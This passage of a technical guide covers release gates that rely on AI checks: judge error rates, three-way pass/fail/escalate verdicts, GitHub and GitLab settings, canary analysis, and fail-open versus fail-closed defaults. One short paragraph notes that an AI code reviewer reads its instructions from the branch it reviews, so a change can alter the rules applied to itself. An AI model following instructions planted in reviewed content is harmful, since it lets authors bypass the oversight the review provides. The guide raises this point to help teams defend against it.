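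Suppose the old version is right 80% of the time and the new one 75%. The judge accepts 95% of correct outputs from both versions, but it wrongly accepts 40% of the old version's bad outputs and 60% of the new version's. It will therefore accept 86.25% of the new version's outputs. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the old version gives an estimated accuracy of 84%, so a 5-point drop looks like a 4-point improvement. More test runs would only make the team more confident in this wrong conclusion.

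Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, using answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. The paper measures a judge's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad has a J of 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. On maths questions, the J values were closer, at 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen.

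The correction divides by J, so a low J also magnifies any mismatch. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the correction with shared error rates was further from the truth than the judge's raw scores.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the team should not use the same error rates for both models. Using the same rates may still be unsafe when the interval includes zero, because a small sample can miss a real difference.

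This check requires people to label some of each new version's outputs, and a team can use the same labels in PPI++, a method that stayed reliable in Fiedler's simulations. PPI++ starts with the share of outputs that people accepted in the labelled sample, then adjusts for how typical that sample was. Suppose people accept 75% of 200 outputs. The judge accepts 88% of the same 200 but 86% of all the outputs, so the sample was probably a little easier than average. PPI++ then lowers the 75% estimate by up to 2 points, depending on how closely the judge's scores follow the human labels.

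### A gate that never used its middle outcome

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes four weeks of using a three-way gate on a company's marketing analytics chatbot, which had not yet reached customers. The gate ran on every merge to the main branch and measured five things.

| Measure | Required to promote |
|---|---|
| Tests completed without a detected problem | At least 80% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | At least 90% |
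| Response time for the slowest 5% of tests | Starts below 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers with sources, where the test required them | At least 80% |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five requirements. It rolls a version back if any measure falls below 70% of its requirement, which is 56% for sources. It holds any version in between, and the engineering team has to decide what to do with it. The published pseudocode treats higher values as better for every measure, including response time, so a team that copies it should correct this to avoid rolling back the fastest versions.

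In 38 runs, the gate promoted 36 versions and rolled back two. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the relevant answers had sources. The gate never held a version, so the study provides no evidence about how often a hold is justified or how well engineers resolve one.

One reason for the lack of holds is that the gate compares the observed rates with the requirements and ignores the uncertainty in those rates. The safety rate on the largest test set, which had 133 tests, was 97%. Even if all 133 tests counted towards that rate, the Wilson interval would be 93% to 99%. Under Bhardwaj's rule, the result would be inconclusive against a 95% requirement, and none of the other runs would have passed on safety either. At an observed rate of 97%, the team would need about 460 tests to pass.

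The study also compared the gate's judgements with those of an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 60 individual test cases, of which the gate had accepted 40 and rejected 20. They agreed on 38 cases, or 63%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.13.

Much of the disagreement arose because the gate and the judge assessed different things. Of the 20 cases the gate rejected, 16 had taken too long and four had gone to the wrong part of the system or had a measurement problem. The judge received only the text of the answers and accepted 13 of the 20. This supports the study's conclusion that a gate should measure response time and routing separately from content.

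The other nine disagreements are more worrying. The judge rejected nine of the 40 cases that the gate had accepted, for faults such as cut-off answers and invented product features. If the judge was right and those 40 cases were typical, only about three quarters of the chatbot's answers were acceptable, which is below both the required 80% and the 98% average that the gate reported. Human reviewers did not resolve whether the judge was right, since the two who rated the same cases agreed only moderately more than chance (kappa 0.36).

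### Run more or ask a person

The right response to an inconclusive result depends on its cause.

| Cause | Next step |
|---|---|
| Too few runs, with an observed rate several points from the requirement | Run more, up to a limit set in advance |
| An observed rate almost equal to the requirement | Ask a person whether the version is good enough |
| A real drop that is smaller than δ | Ask a person whether the benefits justify it |
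| Too few different test cases | Write or collect more cases |
| Unknown or changed judge errors | Have people label some of the new version's outputs |

A team can estimate in advance whether more runs will help. If the requirement is 85%, a pass takes about 200 runs when the observed rate stays at 90%, and about 4,900 when it stays at 86%.

Whether to add more runs also depends on their price. At $0.15 per run, going from 50 to 200 runs costs $22.50, less than a $50 review. Bhardwaj estimates $5 to $15 per run for complex agents, and at $10 those 150 additional runs cost $1,500. The team should add new runs to the earlier ones instead of starting again, because discarding bad results until a good set appears is another way of stopping at a lucky streak. It should also use Wald's test or another method designed for repeated checks.

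A reviewer who sees only "45 of 50" cannot improve on the formula's estimate of the true pass rate. But the reviewer can read the five unacceptable outputs. If all five are slightly too long, the version may be fit for release. If one of them tells a customer to delete their account, the reviewer can stop the release even though the pass rate is the same.

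## Fitting a third outcome into release software built for two

Most release pipelines have no simple way to report an escalation because they treat each step as a program that either succeeded or failed. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code. According to GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions*, zero means success and any other whole number means failure. After a failure, GitHub skips the actions that follow.

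Suppose a team writes its AI check to return 0 for pass, 1 for fail and 2 for escalate. GitHub would treat both 1 and 2 as failures. A crash usually returns a non-zero code too, so the author of the change couldn't tell whether the check had found a defect, escalated or crashed. Returning 0 and writing "please review" in the log would be worse, because the release would continue even if nobody read it. To escalate, the check has to hold the release, for example through a pending status, a missing approval or a paused rollout.

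### Which results let a change merge on GitHub

A team can set GitHub to block a merge until certain checks have succeeded on the latest commit. GitHub's *Status checks* lists the results a check can report, and GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains which count as success.

| Result of a required check | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|
| Success | Allows it |
| Neutral | Allows it |
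| Skipped | Allows it |
| Failure, timed out, cancelled or action required | Blocks it |
| Pending, or no report yet | Blocks it |

A "neutral" result lets the change merge, so it suits an advisory service such as Anthropic's Code Review but not a gate that should hold a change when the verdict is uncertain. "Action required" is closer to an escalation, because it means that the check has finished and someone has to act before the merge. A script can't produce this result through its exit code, so the team would need a program that reports "action required" through GitHub's API and changes it to "success" once a reviewer approves.

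Anyone who can write to a repository can set the result of any status check in it, so the author of a change could clear an escalation without asking the reviewer. To prevent this, the team can require the result to come from one specific app.

### Holding a deployment for a named person

GitHub has a built-in approval step that can serve as a gate just before production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that a team can list up to six people or groups as reviewers for a deployment target. A job that deploys to that target must wait until one of them approves, and it cannot read the target's passwords and keys before then. If nobody approves within 30 days, the job fails. By default, administrators can bypass the rule and reviewers can approve deployments they started themselves, but the team can switch off both exceptions.

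This step holds every deployment to the target, even those the AI check passed. To hold only the doubtful ones, a team can use a custom protection rule, a feature in public preview. GitHub notifies an outside program, which approves or rejects the deployment. The program could approve a pass and reject a fail immediately. For an escalation, it could ask a reviewer and wait for the decision before replying.

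GitHub waits up to 30 days for the reply and then fails the job. A crashed check doesn't reply either, so an outage could look like an escalation for a month. The team therefore needs a separate alarm for when the check stops working.

GitLab's equivalent is a manual job, a pipeline step that runs only when a person starts it. According to GitLab's *Control how jobs run*, a blocking manual job stops the pipeline at that stage. If the project also enables "Pipelines must succeed", the change cannot merge until someone runs the job. Anyone who may merge to the branch can run it, unless the team restricts it to a list of approvers, which requires a paid plan.

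GitLab decides which jobs a pipeline will contain before the pipeline starts, and therefore before the AI check runs. A blocking manual job in the same pipeline would stop even the changes that the check passes. One solution is for the check to start a second pipeline that contains the manual job only if the verdict is escalate. Another is to use approvals, as Cloudflare's reviewer does on GitLab.

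### Settings that let a change through without a decision

Some settings let a release continue when the check was unsure or never ran. On GitHub, the effect of skipping a check depends on whether the team skips a whole workflow (a file that defines one or more jobs) or a single job. If a team limits a workflow to certain files, a change to other files leaves the required check pending indefinitely, which blocks the merge. If the team puts the condition on the job instead, GitHub skips the job, reports success and allows the merge, which is convenient for a help page that needs no AI review.

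A workflow might use one job to collect the changed lines and a second to send them to the model. If the first job fails, GitHub skips the second. This is dangerous because the skipped check may not block the merge, even though no model has checked the change. GitHub recommends adding the condition `always()`, which makes the second job run anyway. That job then has to fail if its input is missing.

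On GitLab, a manual job is optional if its `allow_failure` setting is true, and a pipeline can succeed without anyone running an optional job. By default, a manual job blocks the pipeline if `when: manual` is written inside a `rules` section, and is optional otherwise. Setting `allow_failure: false` makes the job block the pipeline in either case.

If a GitLab project requires pipelines to succeed, skipping an entire pipeline blocks the merge unless the project has enabled the option "Skipped pipelines are considered successful", which lets the change merge without any of the pipeline's checks.

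Timers can cause the same problem. GitHub can delay a deployment for up to 30 days, and GitLab can delay a job for up to a week. If a team relies only on a delay to give people time to object, the release goes ahead when the time runs out, even if nobody has looked at it.

### When an AI review counts as an approval

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, normally comments on a pull request (GitHub's term for a merge request) and assesses whether it is ready to approve, but its review doesn't count towards the approvals a repository requires. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths.

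If a repository requires one approval, Copilot can give it, and a person has to approve the change only when Copilot does not. This works as a simple form of escalation, but a missing approval could mean that Copilot found a defect, reached no clear verdict or never finished its review. Unless the team assigns a reviewer, the change also waits until someone happens to look at it. In a repository that requires two approvals, Copilot can give one of them, so only one person has to approve.

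According to GitHub's guide to the reviewer, Copilot takes its instructions from the branch under review. A pull request can therefore change the instructions that Copilot applies to it. A team that lets Copilot approve changes could exclude the instruction files from the paths Copilot may approve.

GitLab's AI reviewer, Duo, performs what GitLab calls an "initial review". The GitLab proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let Duo approve changes or request corrections, with a setting for whether its approval counts. Duo's comments can already block a merge in projects that require people to resolve every discussion first. *MR Code review*, a GitLab feature request from February 2026, proposes an option to exempt Duo's comments from that rule. Without this option, a tentative comment from Duo holds up a merge just as a colleague's definite objection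 does.

### Two thresholds in Kayenta and Spinnaker

Canary tools handled results between pass and fail before AI reviewers did. Google and Netflix developed Kayenta, which scores a canary from 0 to 100, and connected it to Spinnaker, an open-source system that runs release pipelines. The score depends on how many of the new version's measurements, such as error rate and response time, are no worse than those of a fresh copy of the old version. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes two thresholds that divide the scores into three bands, with the middle band labeled "marginal".

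The sources differ on what follows a marginal score. Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, wrote when the tool was launched that such a score "can trigger a human approval path". Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* describes a different procedure, in which an analysis consists of several runs. If any run scores below the marginal threshold, the canary fails immediately. Otherwise it continues, and the final run has to reach the pass threshold. The guide suggests thresholds of 75 and 95 and three runs of an hour each, which would give these results:

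| First run | Second run | Third run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 88 | 96 | Pass |
| 98 | 97 | 90 | Fail after the third run |
| 98 | 70 | None | Fail after the second run |

A marginal score therefore means "keep running" until the last run, when it means "fail". A person decides only if the team adds an approval step to its pipeline.

A score in the middle band also doesn't mean the result is uncertain. If nine of ten equally weighted measurements pass and one is clearly worse, the score is 90, which is marginal, no matter how strong the evidence is that the one got worse. Uncertain measurements tend to count as passes, because the tool flags a difference only when a 98% confidence interval lies entirely outside a tolerance band. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23%, more than the 20% the team allows, but the measurement passes because the data vary too much.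 Under Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions, noisy data like these could make the result inconclusive. Spinnaker advises collecting at least 50 data points per measurement in each run, which makes such cases less common.

Missing data can also turn into a pass. One setting replaces missing values with zeros, which makes sense for an error counter that records nothing when there are no errors. But if the monitoring breaks for both versions, the tool compares zeros with zeros and passes the measurement. Without this setting, the tool normally leaves the measurement out of the score, and a group of measurements with no data gets 100. *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends putting an important measurement in a group by itself so that its failure fails the group. But if its data are missing, that group gets 100 unless the team has marked the data as mandatory.

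Spinnaker fails the canary automatically if at least half of the measurements have no data. With ten measurements, four could be missing and the canary could still score 100. Measurements filled with zeros don't count as missing.

### Pausing a rollout

Argo Rollouts, a release tool for Kubernetes, has a third outcome between pass and fail. A team can define one condition for success and another for failure, such as an error rate below 1% and an error rate above 5%. If the rate is 3%, the analysis is inconclusive, and the tool pauses the rollout until someone resumes or aborts it.

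A paused rollout is riskier than a paused merge because some customers are already using the new version. In Google's canary example, 1% of all requests would keep failing until the reviewer decided. A paused rollout therefore needs a short deadline, after which the pipeline should restore the old version.

### The case for a plain verdict

Google's Canary Analysis Service has no middle outcome. It runs a series of statistical checks, and if any check fails, the verdict is FAIL. In Spinnaker, other results can outweigh a failure in the average unless the team has marked the measurement as critical. A separate rollout tool receives the verdict from Google's service and continues the release, reverses it or alerts a person, so the service itself never changes anything in production. If an outage prevents a verdict, the result is NONE, which most tools treat as if they had failed to reach the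 service.

Davidovič and Beyer argue that withholding a confidence score spares each rollout tool from needing its own logic, and also that the score might be meaningless. Some of the service's tests are standard statistics, but others are rules of thumb that imitate how a person would compare two graphs, and a percentage derived from those could look more precise than it is. An AI model's stated confidence can mislead in the same way.

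Spinnaker's guide supports keeping the decision in one place. It warns that if every team manages its own canary settings, "nobody will know what is happening" and people will be afraid to change anything. Sending doubtful cases to people may also be impractical. An engineer at Waze, quoted by Kaul and Phillips, said that with more than 1,000 pipelines, any human intervention in canary analysis could be a huge blocker.

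But a plain verdict leaves out information that people need. When Google's service has no earlier releases to show what is normal for a measurement, it uses its most lenient behaviour. The rollout tool then receives the same PASS it would after hundreds of comparable releases. Without stored scores, a team also can't see which changes only just passed. A reviewer who receives an escalated change needs to know why the result was uncertain.

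These arguments conflict less if the check applies the thresholds and the pipeline receives only the verdict. The check can take the type of change as an input, estimate the risk and return pass, fail or escalate. Under the example thresholds, help-page text or an urgent security repair with a 1% risk would pass, while ordinary code or a database migration with the same risk would be escalated. The pipeline would not need the 1% figure, but the check could log it with the thresholds and the model version. Google's service similarly gives the rollout tool a plain verdict and gives people an explanation in words and graphs.

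The organisation still has to decide who sets the thresholds. The team that runs a service knows best what an outage would cost, so it could give those figures to the team that maintains the check, which could use them with the check's error records to calculate the thresholds.

### Following one change through the gate

The pseudocode below shows a code-change gate with all three verdicts. The pipeline releases a commit only when its state is RELEASABLE. The two-day deadline is an example.

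```
when the author adds commit c:
    current = c
    cancel any open review request
    state = CHECKING
    start the AI check on c

when the check returns a verdict on c:
    if c is not current, or state is not CHECKING: ignore it
    pass:      state = RELEASABLE
    fail:      state = BLOCKED
    escalate:  state = WAITING
               ask the named reviewer to decide within two days

when the reviewer decides on c:
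    if c is not current, or state is not WAITING: ignore it
    approve:   state = RELEASABLE
    reject:    state = BLOCKED

when the deadline for c passes:
    if c is not current, or state is not WAITING: ignore it
    state = EXPIRED
    alert the team
```

If the check returns no valid verdict, the change stays in CHECKING until the team's rule for a no-answer applies.

Suppose the check escalates commit A, and the author adds commit B while the reviewer is still reading A. If the reviewer then approves A, the gate ignores the approval because A is no longer current, and B needs its own verdict. Without this rule, the approval could release code that the reviewer has never seen.

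Similarly, GitHub's required checks must succeed on the latest commit, and a new commit cancels Copilot's approval. Unless the team has turned on automatic reviews of new commits, the change may have to wait until someone requests another review. In GitLab, however, an older successful pipeline for a merge request can allow the merge even though a newer pipeline for the branch has failed.

An expired request blocks the release just as a rejection does, but the log should record them separately. A rejection records a reviewer's judgement, so the team can use rejections to estimate how often changes are defective, but an expiry means only that nobody decided in time.

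The gate also has to keep its state for days, so it should store that state in a database rather than in a running program. Google's canary service stores the state of its analyses this way. The rollout tool submits a request, receives an identifier and uses it to collect the result later. When a bug made all of the service's processes crash every five to ten minutes, the service still answered every request.

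Rerunning the check on the same commit cannot replace an escalation with a pass, because the gate in the pseudocode accepts a verdict only in the CHECKING state. An author can still get a new verdict by adding a trivial commit. If the log links all the verdicts on one merge request, the team can see whether a change passed only after several attempts. Google's service is more vulnerable to retries because it learns from past results. If users keep retrying a release with a dangerous anomaly, the service eventually treats the anomaly as normal.

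## Blocking or approving by default when the check fails to answer

When the check returns no valid verdict, the gate can hold the change or let it through. Holding protects users from defects that the check would have caught, but it delays sound changes, which are usually the large majority. The better choice depends on how long the verdict is likely to be missing and how much harm a defect in that change could do.

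### Which failures a retry can cure

A retry helps with only some kinds of no-answer.

| Kind of no-answer | Does a retry help? |
|---|---|
| Outage at the model supplier | Yes, once the service is back |
| Timeout | Yes if the servers were busy, no if the change always takes too long |
| Malformed output | Often, unless the same input keeps causing the same fault |
| Input too long | No. The author has to split the change, or the team needs a model with a higher limit |
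| Skipped run | No, unless someone first corrects the rule or the missing input that caused the skip |

A team that skips the check on purpose, for example on help pages, has decided it doesn't need a verdict. The gate should record that skip separately from a run that should have happened but didn't.

Malformed output can easily count as a pass. If a script searches the model's reply for the word "fail" and passes the change when the word is absent, an empty reply will pass. The script should look for an explicit verdict in the agreed format and treat everything else as a no-answer.

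Retries also need a limit. The general-purpose Qwen configuration that Zhao and colleagues tested gave no valid reply on about 56% of inputs. Even if each attempt were independent, three attempts would leave about 18% of changes without a verdict (0.56³). The gate should keep the first valid verdict, whatever it is. Random delays between attempts also help, because hundreds of pipelines retrying at once can keep a service overloaded.

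### The case for blocking

Fail-safe defaults are one of eight principles for controlling access to information in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it, instead of allowing access unless a rule forbids it. The designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and the system then refuses access in those cases. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people quickly detect a mistaken refusal, while mistaken access "may go unnoticed in normal use".

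A release gate blocks by default if it releases a commit only when it finds a recorded pass. Many gates instead approve by default, releasing any commit that has no recorded fail. If a process crashes or someone renames the check, a gate that blocks by default stops releasing, and developers soon complain. One that approves by default keeps releasing changes, and nothing looks wrong until one of those changes causes trouble.

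Microsoft's cloud outage on 29 October 2025 shows what can happen when a safeguard fails open. According to Microsoft's statement, quoted by The Stack, a faulty configuration deployment triggered the outage. The company had safeguards to validate and block such deployments, but a software defect let this one bypass them. The defect had the same effect as a decision to fail open, though Microsoft had not made one. InfoQ (2025) mentions reports of disruption at Starbucks and Dairy Queen.

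The principle fits releases less well than files, because the blocked change may be an urgent repair. Saltzer and Schroeder list denial of use among the harms a secure system should prevent, and they describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### The case for letting releases continue

Each required check that fails closed adds another way for releases to stop. Suppose a pipeline has five such checks, each available 99.5% of the time, with independent outages. All five are available at once 97.5% of the time (0.995⁵), so releases are blocked for about 18 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 3.6 hours for a single check.

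If all five checks use the same model supplier, their outages may coincide, and the total could be close to 3.6 hours. But then a team cannot rely on one check as a backup for another.

A fail-closed gate can also block its own repair. If a bug in the gate's code makes every check crash, the fix is itself a code change, so the gate will hold it. The team needs a way to release the fix without the broken check, and it should test that route before an emergency.

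### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of skipping

Let p be the probability that a change is defective, c the share of defects the check catches, L the cost of a false pass and w the cost of each hour of waiting. Releasing a change without the check adds an expected cost of pcL. If 1% of changes are defective, the check catches 60% of them and a false pass costs $20,000, that is

0.01 × 0.60 × $20,000 = $120

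per change. If waiting costs $40 an hour, holding the change is cheaper as long as the check returns within

pcL/w = $120/$40 = 3 hours.

The number of changes in the queue doesn't affect this result if each has its own risk and its own waiting cost. Twenty changes have a combined risk of $2,400 and cost $800 an hour to hold, which again gives three hours. When the queue clears, the team should release the changes one at a time, because a fault is harder to trace when twenty changes go out together.

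Skipping the check also avoids its false blocks. If the check wrongly blocks 5% of sound changes and each false block costs $500, skipping it saves about $25 per change. The net cost of skipping is then $95, and the break-even time is about 2 hours 23 minutes.

A fail-open gate needs an alarm. At the same expected loss of $120 per change, a team that releases 50 changes a day would lose an expected $6,000 for each day the check was down and nobody noticed.

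### A default that changes with time and risk

In this example, the gate should hold the change if the supplier says the service will be back in 20 minutes. If the supplier expects a six-hour outage, there is no reason to wait three hours first. Usually, though, nobody knows how long an outage will last.

A team can hold the change for the break-even time of three hours, then release it if the check is still down. If the outage ends by then, the team pays only for the waiting, which was the cheapest option. If it lasts longer, the team pays $120 for waiting and takes on $120 of risk, a total of $240, when releasing at once would have cost $120. This rule therefore never costs more than twice the best choice in hindsight. Shorter and longer limits have a worse worst case. With a one-hour limit, an outage that ends just after the hour costs $160, when waiting slightly longer would have cost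 about $40. With a six-hour limit, a long outage costs $360 instead of $120.

Records of past outages can improve on this rule. If outages last an hour on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, the expected remaining wait is one hour however long the outage has already lasted, so the gate should keep holding even after three hours. If outages that reach three hours usually go on for most of the day, the three-hour limit makes more sense.

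The break-even time varies widely between types of change. The false-pass costs below come from the earlier threshold examples and, like the waiting costs, are hypothetical. The check catches 60% of defects in every row, and the times don't account for false blocks.

| Type of change | Risk of a defect | False pass | Waiting per hour | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-page text | 1% | $200 | $5 | 14 minutes |
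| Ordinary code | 1% | $20,000 | $40 | 3 hours |
| Login code | 5% | $20,000 | $40 | 15 hours |
| Database migration | 1% | $200,000 | $40 | 30 hours |
| Urgent security repair | 1% | $20,000 | $2,000 | 4 minutes |

The gate has to estimate the risk without the AI check, for example from the size of the change and the files it touches. It should hold the login code and the migration until the check or a person approves them, rather than release them when a timer runs out. The login code's 5% risk is above the 2.4% threshold at which blocking has a lower expected loss than passing when no reviewer is available, and the damage from a migration may be irreversible.

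These times assume that the hourly cost of waiting is constant, that the costs used are roughly right, and that changes arriving during an outage are no riskier than usual. The last assumption fails when the change itself prevents the check from answering, for example because it is too long for the model. Waiting won't produce a verdict on such a change, so it should go to a person immediately. The hourly cost can also vary, since holding a change overnight may cost nothing if the team wouldn't have released it before morning. The timer should therefore count only the hours in which waiting causes a loss.

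### How Kubernetes makes the choice explicit

Kubernetes, open-source software that runs applications across a cluster of machines, has a setting for whether to block a request when a check fails to answer. Requests to create, change or delete something in the cluster go to its API server, which can send them to an outside program, called an admission webhook, for approval. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two values for the webhook's `failurePolicy` setting. If the webhook times out or returns an error, the API server rejects the request under Fail and lets it continue under Ignore. A valid rejection from the webhook blocks the request under both settings.

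An administrator can choose a different value for each kind of request. In one example from the documentation, one webhook handles most requests and uses Ignore, while a second handles requests that change permissions and uses Fail. Both can call the same program. Users with a special "breakglass" permission skip the second webhook, so an outage need not stop everyone from changing permissions.

The default that applies when an administrator doesn't choose varies between tools and versions. Kubernetes changed its default from Ignore to Fail in version 1 of the webhook interface, according to its *Deprecated API Migration Guide*. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of an application run, installs its webhooks with Ignore, according to *Admission Webhooks*, its documentation for version 2.13. A team that always wants validation has to switch them to Fail.

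Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends setting webhooks that modify requests to Ignore, which lets requests through when the webhook fails, and using a separate step to validate the final result. It also recommends starting new webhooks of this type on Ignore in a test area of the cluster. An AI gate could likewise fail open during its first weeks, when faults in the gate itself are most likely.

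The guide also describes how a webhook can block its own recovery. When the machine running the webhook fails, Kubernetes tries to start the webhook's program on another machine, but the program cannot move if the webhook's own rules reject that request. Two webhooks that check each other's programs can get stuck in the same way if both go down at once. To prevent a webhook from blocking itself, the guide recommends exempting the part of the cluster where it runs. A team with an AI gate could similarly exempt the gate's own code from the AI check and require two human approvals instead.

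iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise, gives a generalised account of such an outage at the company Jetstack. The webhook became unreachable, and the Fail setting made the API server reject every request the webhook covered. These included the changes that engineers needed to make to restore the service. The exercise's fastest safe fix is to switch the webhook to Ignore. An engineer who blogs as zwindler describes a related problem after an upgrade. On its first start, the API server tried to create a default network object, and a policy webhook with the Fail setting intercepted the request.

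Both settings depend on timeouts. A webhook has 10 seconds to reply by default and 30 at most, which is too short for a review like Cloudflare's, whose median run took over three and a half minutes. A team could instead run the AI review earlier and have the webhook look up the stored verdict.

A timeout can also stop Ignore from working. SysEleven's *Implications of custom WebhookConfigurations* explains that if the program that sent the request gives up before the webhook times out, the request fails even under Ignore. Giving the inner step the shorter limit prevents this. SUSE's admission controller enforces a similar rule by rejecting any policy time limit longer than the webhook's. In a release pipeline, the AI check must time out early enough for the gate to apply its default before the job expires.

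### Counting missing verdicts separately

Suppose a check reviews 1,000 changes and returns 920 passes, 50 fails and 30 no-answers. Reviewers find that 40 of the 50 fails (80%) were correct. If the log counts the 30 no-answers as fails and none of those changes is defective, only 40 of 80 fails (50%) appear correct, and the team may loosen a check that works well. The team also can't see the 3% no-answer rate in the log, so nobody looks for the outage. If the log counts the no-answers as passes and one of those changes causes an incident, the team will blame the check for missing a defect in a change it never examined.

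According to Cai's *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging Best Practices*, the user gets error code 403 when a webhook validly rejects a request, and code 500 when the call times out, fails to connect or returns a malformed reply. Kubernetes also counts rejections by cause. In the documentation's sample output, one webhook has 13 valid rejections, while two others have one rejection each because the call failed. This counter includes failed calls only when the failure policy is Fail, so a team that uses Ignore needs another way to count them.

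Two test designs from 2026 count missing results separately from failures. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 506 pairs of videos. Each pair shows one physically possible event and one impossible event, and the model has to pick the possible one. Each model judged every pair under four settings, which differed in, for example, the number of video frames. Three or four correct answers count as a pass, and one or none as a fail. A two–two split is inconclusive, and a test is incomplete if any of its runs fails or the model abstains in any of them. The researchers report the verdict rate, which is the share of tests that end in a pass or a fail.

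The verdict rate shows when a score rises only because the system decided fewer tests. After a change to the test software for Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, accuracy on decided tests rose from 48.5% to 51.1%. A gate that checked only accuracy would have recorded an improvement, although decided tests fell from 470 to 442 and correct ones from 228 to 226.

Counting every undecided test as a fail distorts the result in the other direction. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano was right on 286 of its 405 decided tests, or 70.6%. Another 90 tests were inconclusive and 11 were incomplete. If all 101 counted as fails, the score would drop to 56.5%, and a team couldn't tell from that number whether the model had made more mistakes or some runs had broken.

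*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on structural engineering tasks such as modelling a steel frame. Each task has a list of conditions, each marked as pass, fail, inapplicable or unavailable. "Inapplicable" means that the task doesn't require the condition. "Unavailable" means that a required result is missing, for example because a run timed out or a program couldn't read its output. An AI judge assesses the conditions about an answer's wording, with a limit of 120 seconds and three attempts.

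The main success rate in this design counts an unavailable result as a failure. This works for measuring how often the whole system completes a task, because a crashed run is of no use to an engineer, but it would be a poor measure of how well the agent reasons. The design records unavailable results separately, so researchers can calculate both measures. Qin and colleagues also logged 88 reruns caused by infrastructure problems separately from the 4,950 scored results, but they published only totals, so readers cannot tell what went wrong in each rerun.

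Some of the tasks require the agent to refuse an unsafe or incomplete request. To pass, the agent must withhold the calculation and also ask for the missing information or explain the problem, because a crashed agent would produce no calculation either. A release gate could likewise require each of its specialist agents to report that it has finished, even if it found nothing.

### Retries, substitutes and overrides

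A retry should come first when it can fix the failure, because it takes little effort and uses the same check. If retries fail, the team can compare the other options. The table uses ordinary code with a 1% risk. The usual check catches 60% of defects, a substitute model catches 40%, and both wrongly stop 5% of sound changes. As in the threshold examples, the reviewer misses 30% of defects and wrongly stops 5% of sound changes.

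| Response | Expected cost per change |
|---|---|
| Wait t hours for the usual check | $105 + $40t |
| Ask the reviewer now | $135 |
| Use the substitute model now | $145 |
| Release without a verdict | $200 |

For the first 45 minutes, waiting costs less than asking the reviewer, and for the first hour it costs less than using the substitute. Releasing without a verdict is the most expensive of the immediate options, so in this example a gate should fail open only when it has neither a reviewer nor a substitute. The $50 review cost assumes that reviewers have time. During a long outage they may not have time for every change, so the riskiest changes should go to them first.

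A second model greatly improves availability if it fails independently of the first. If each is available 99.5% of the time, both are down 0.0025% of the time. A deployment that needs five checks, each with such a substitute, would be blocked for about five minutes a month instead of 18 hours. Cloudflare's fallback to an older model of the same family is less independent, because an outage at the supplier can stop both. The substitute also needs its own thresholds.

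Checks with fixed rules keep working when the model supplier is down. Kubernetes recommends its built-in rules over webhooks where possible, partly because they need no separate server. But if the tests and linters already run on every change, the 1% risk already includes their effect, and passing them again provides no new evidence. To catch some of what the AI check would have caught, the team has to add something, such as a slower set of tests or a longer canary.

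A canary can reduce the need to wait for the check. The canary in the earlier example lowers the average cost of a false pass to $2,180, so skipping the AI check adds only $13 of risk per change. That would justify waiting about 20 minutes, or not at all if the check's false blocks cost $25 per change. The team can also run the missed check after the release and restore the old version if the change fails. This resembles the Kubernetes advice to validate the final result, but it works only for changes the team can reverse.

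An override leaves the decision to a person, and the log should record who released the change, why, and which verdict was missing. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that systems that record a breach instead of preventing it cannot guarantee that anyone will discover it. An override log has a similar weakness if nobody reads it, so the team should run the check on every logged change once the service is back.

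An override should skip only the missing check and leave the later safeguards in place. Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for delivering web traffic, had an outage on 9 October 2025. A defect had created incompatible configuration data two days earlier, and the protection system at first stopped it from spreading. A manual clean-up then bypassed that protection, and the data spread beyond the canary sites. If the clean-up had gone through the canary stage, the damage might have been limited to those sites.

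### When false blocks teach people to bypass the gate

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, psychological acceptability, is that a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. If a gate often stops sound changes, people will get used to bypassing it.

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, of which ten are defective. The check correctly fails six of the defective changes and wrongly fails about 50 of the sound ones (5%). Outages of the five fail-closed checks block another 25. The gate has stopped 81 changes, but only six of them (7%) because the check found a real defect. An engineer who overrides every block without reading the findings will be right about 93% of the time.

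The habit removes much of the gate's value. If engineers release half of the changes that the check correctly fails, the share of defects it stops drops from 60% to 30%, and its value from $120 to $60 per change. False blocks and delays still cost as much as before. Davidovič and Beyer describe how ignored canary failures can lead to a broken release.

Labelling outages separately raises the share of blocks that are for real defects. If the gate shows "check unavailable" for the 25 changes held by outages, six of the remaining 56 blocks (11%) are for real defects. If the team also lowers the rate of wrong fails from 5% to 1%, the share rises to 38%, which makes the findings worth an engineer's time to read.

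The gate should also have separate overrides for a missing verdict and for a fail. If one button covers both, engineers who press it during every supplier outage will get used to it, and may press it when the check has found a defect. The outage override should work only while a verdict is missing, so that it cannot release a change that the check has failed. If someone switches the whole gate to fail-open during an emergency, that setting should expire after a few hours, because otherwise the gate may stay open long after the outage ends.

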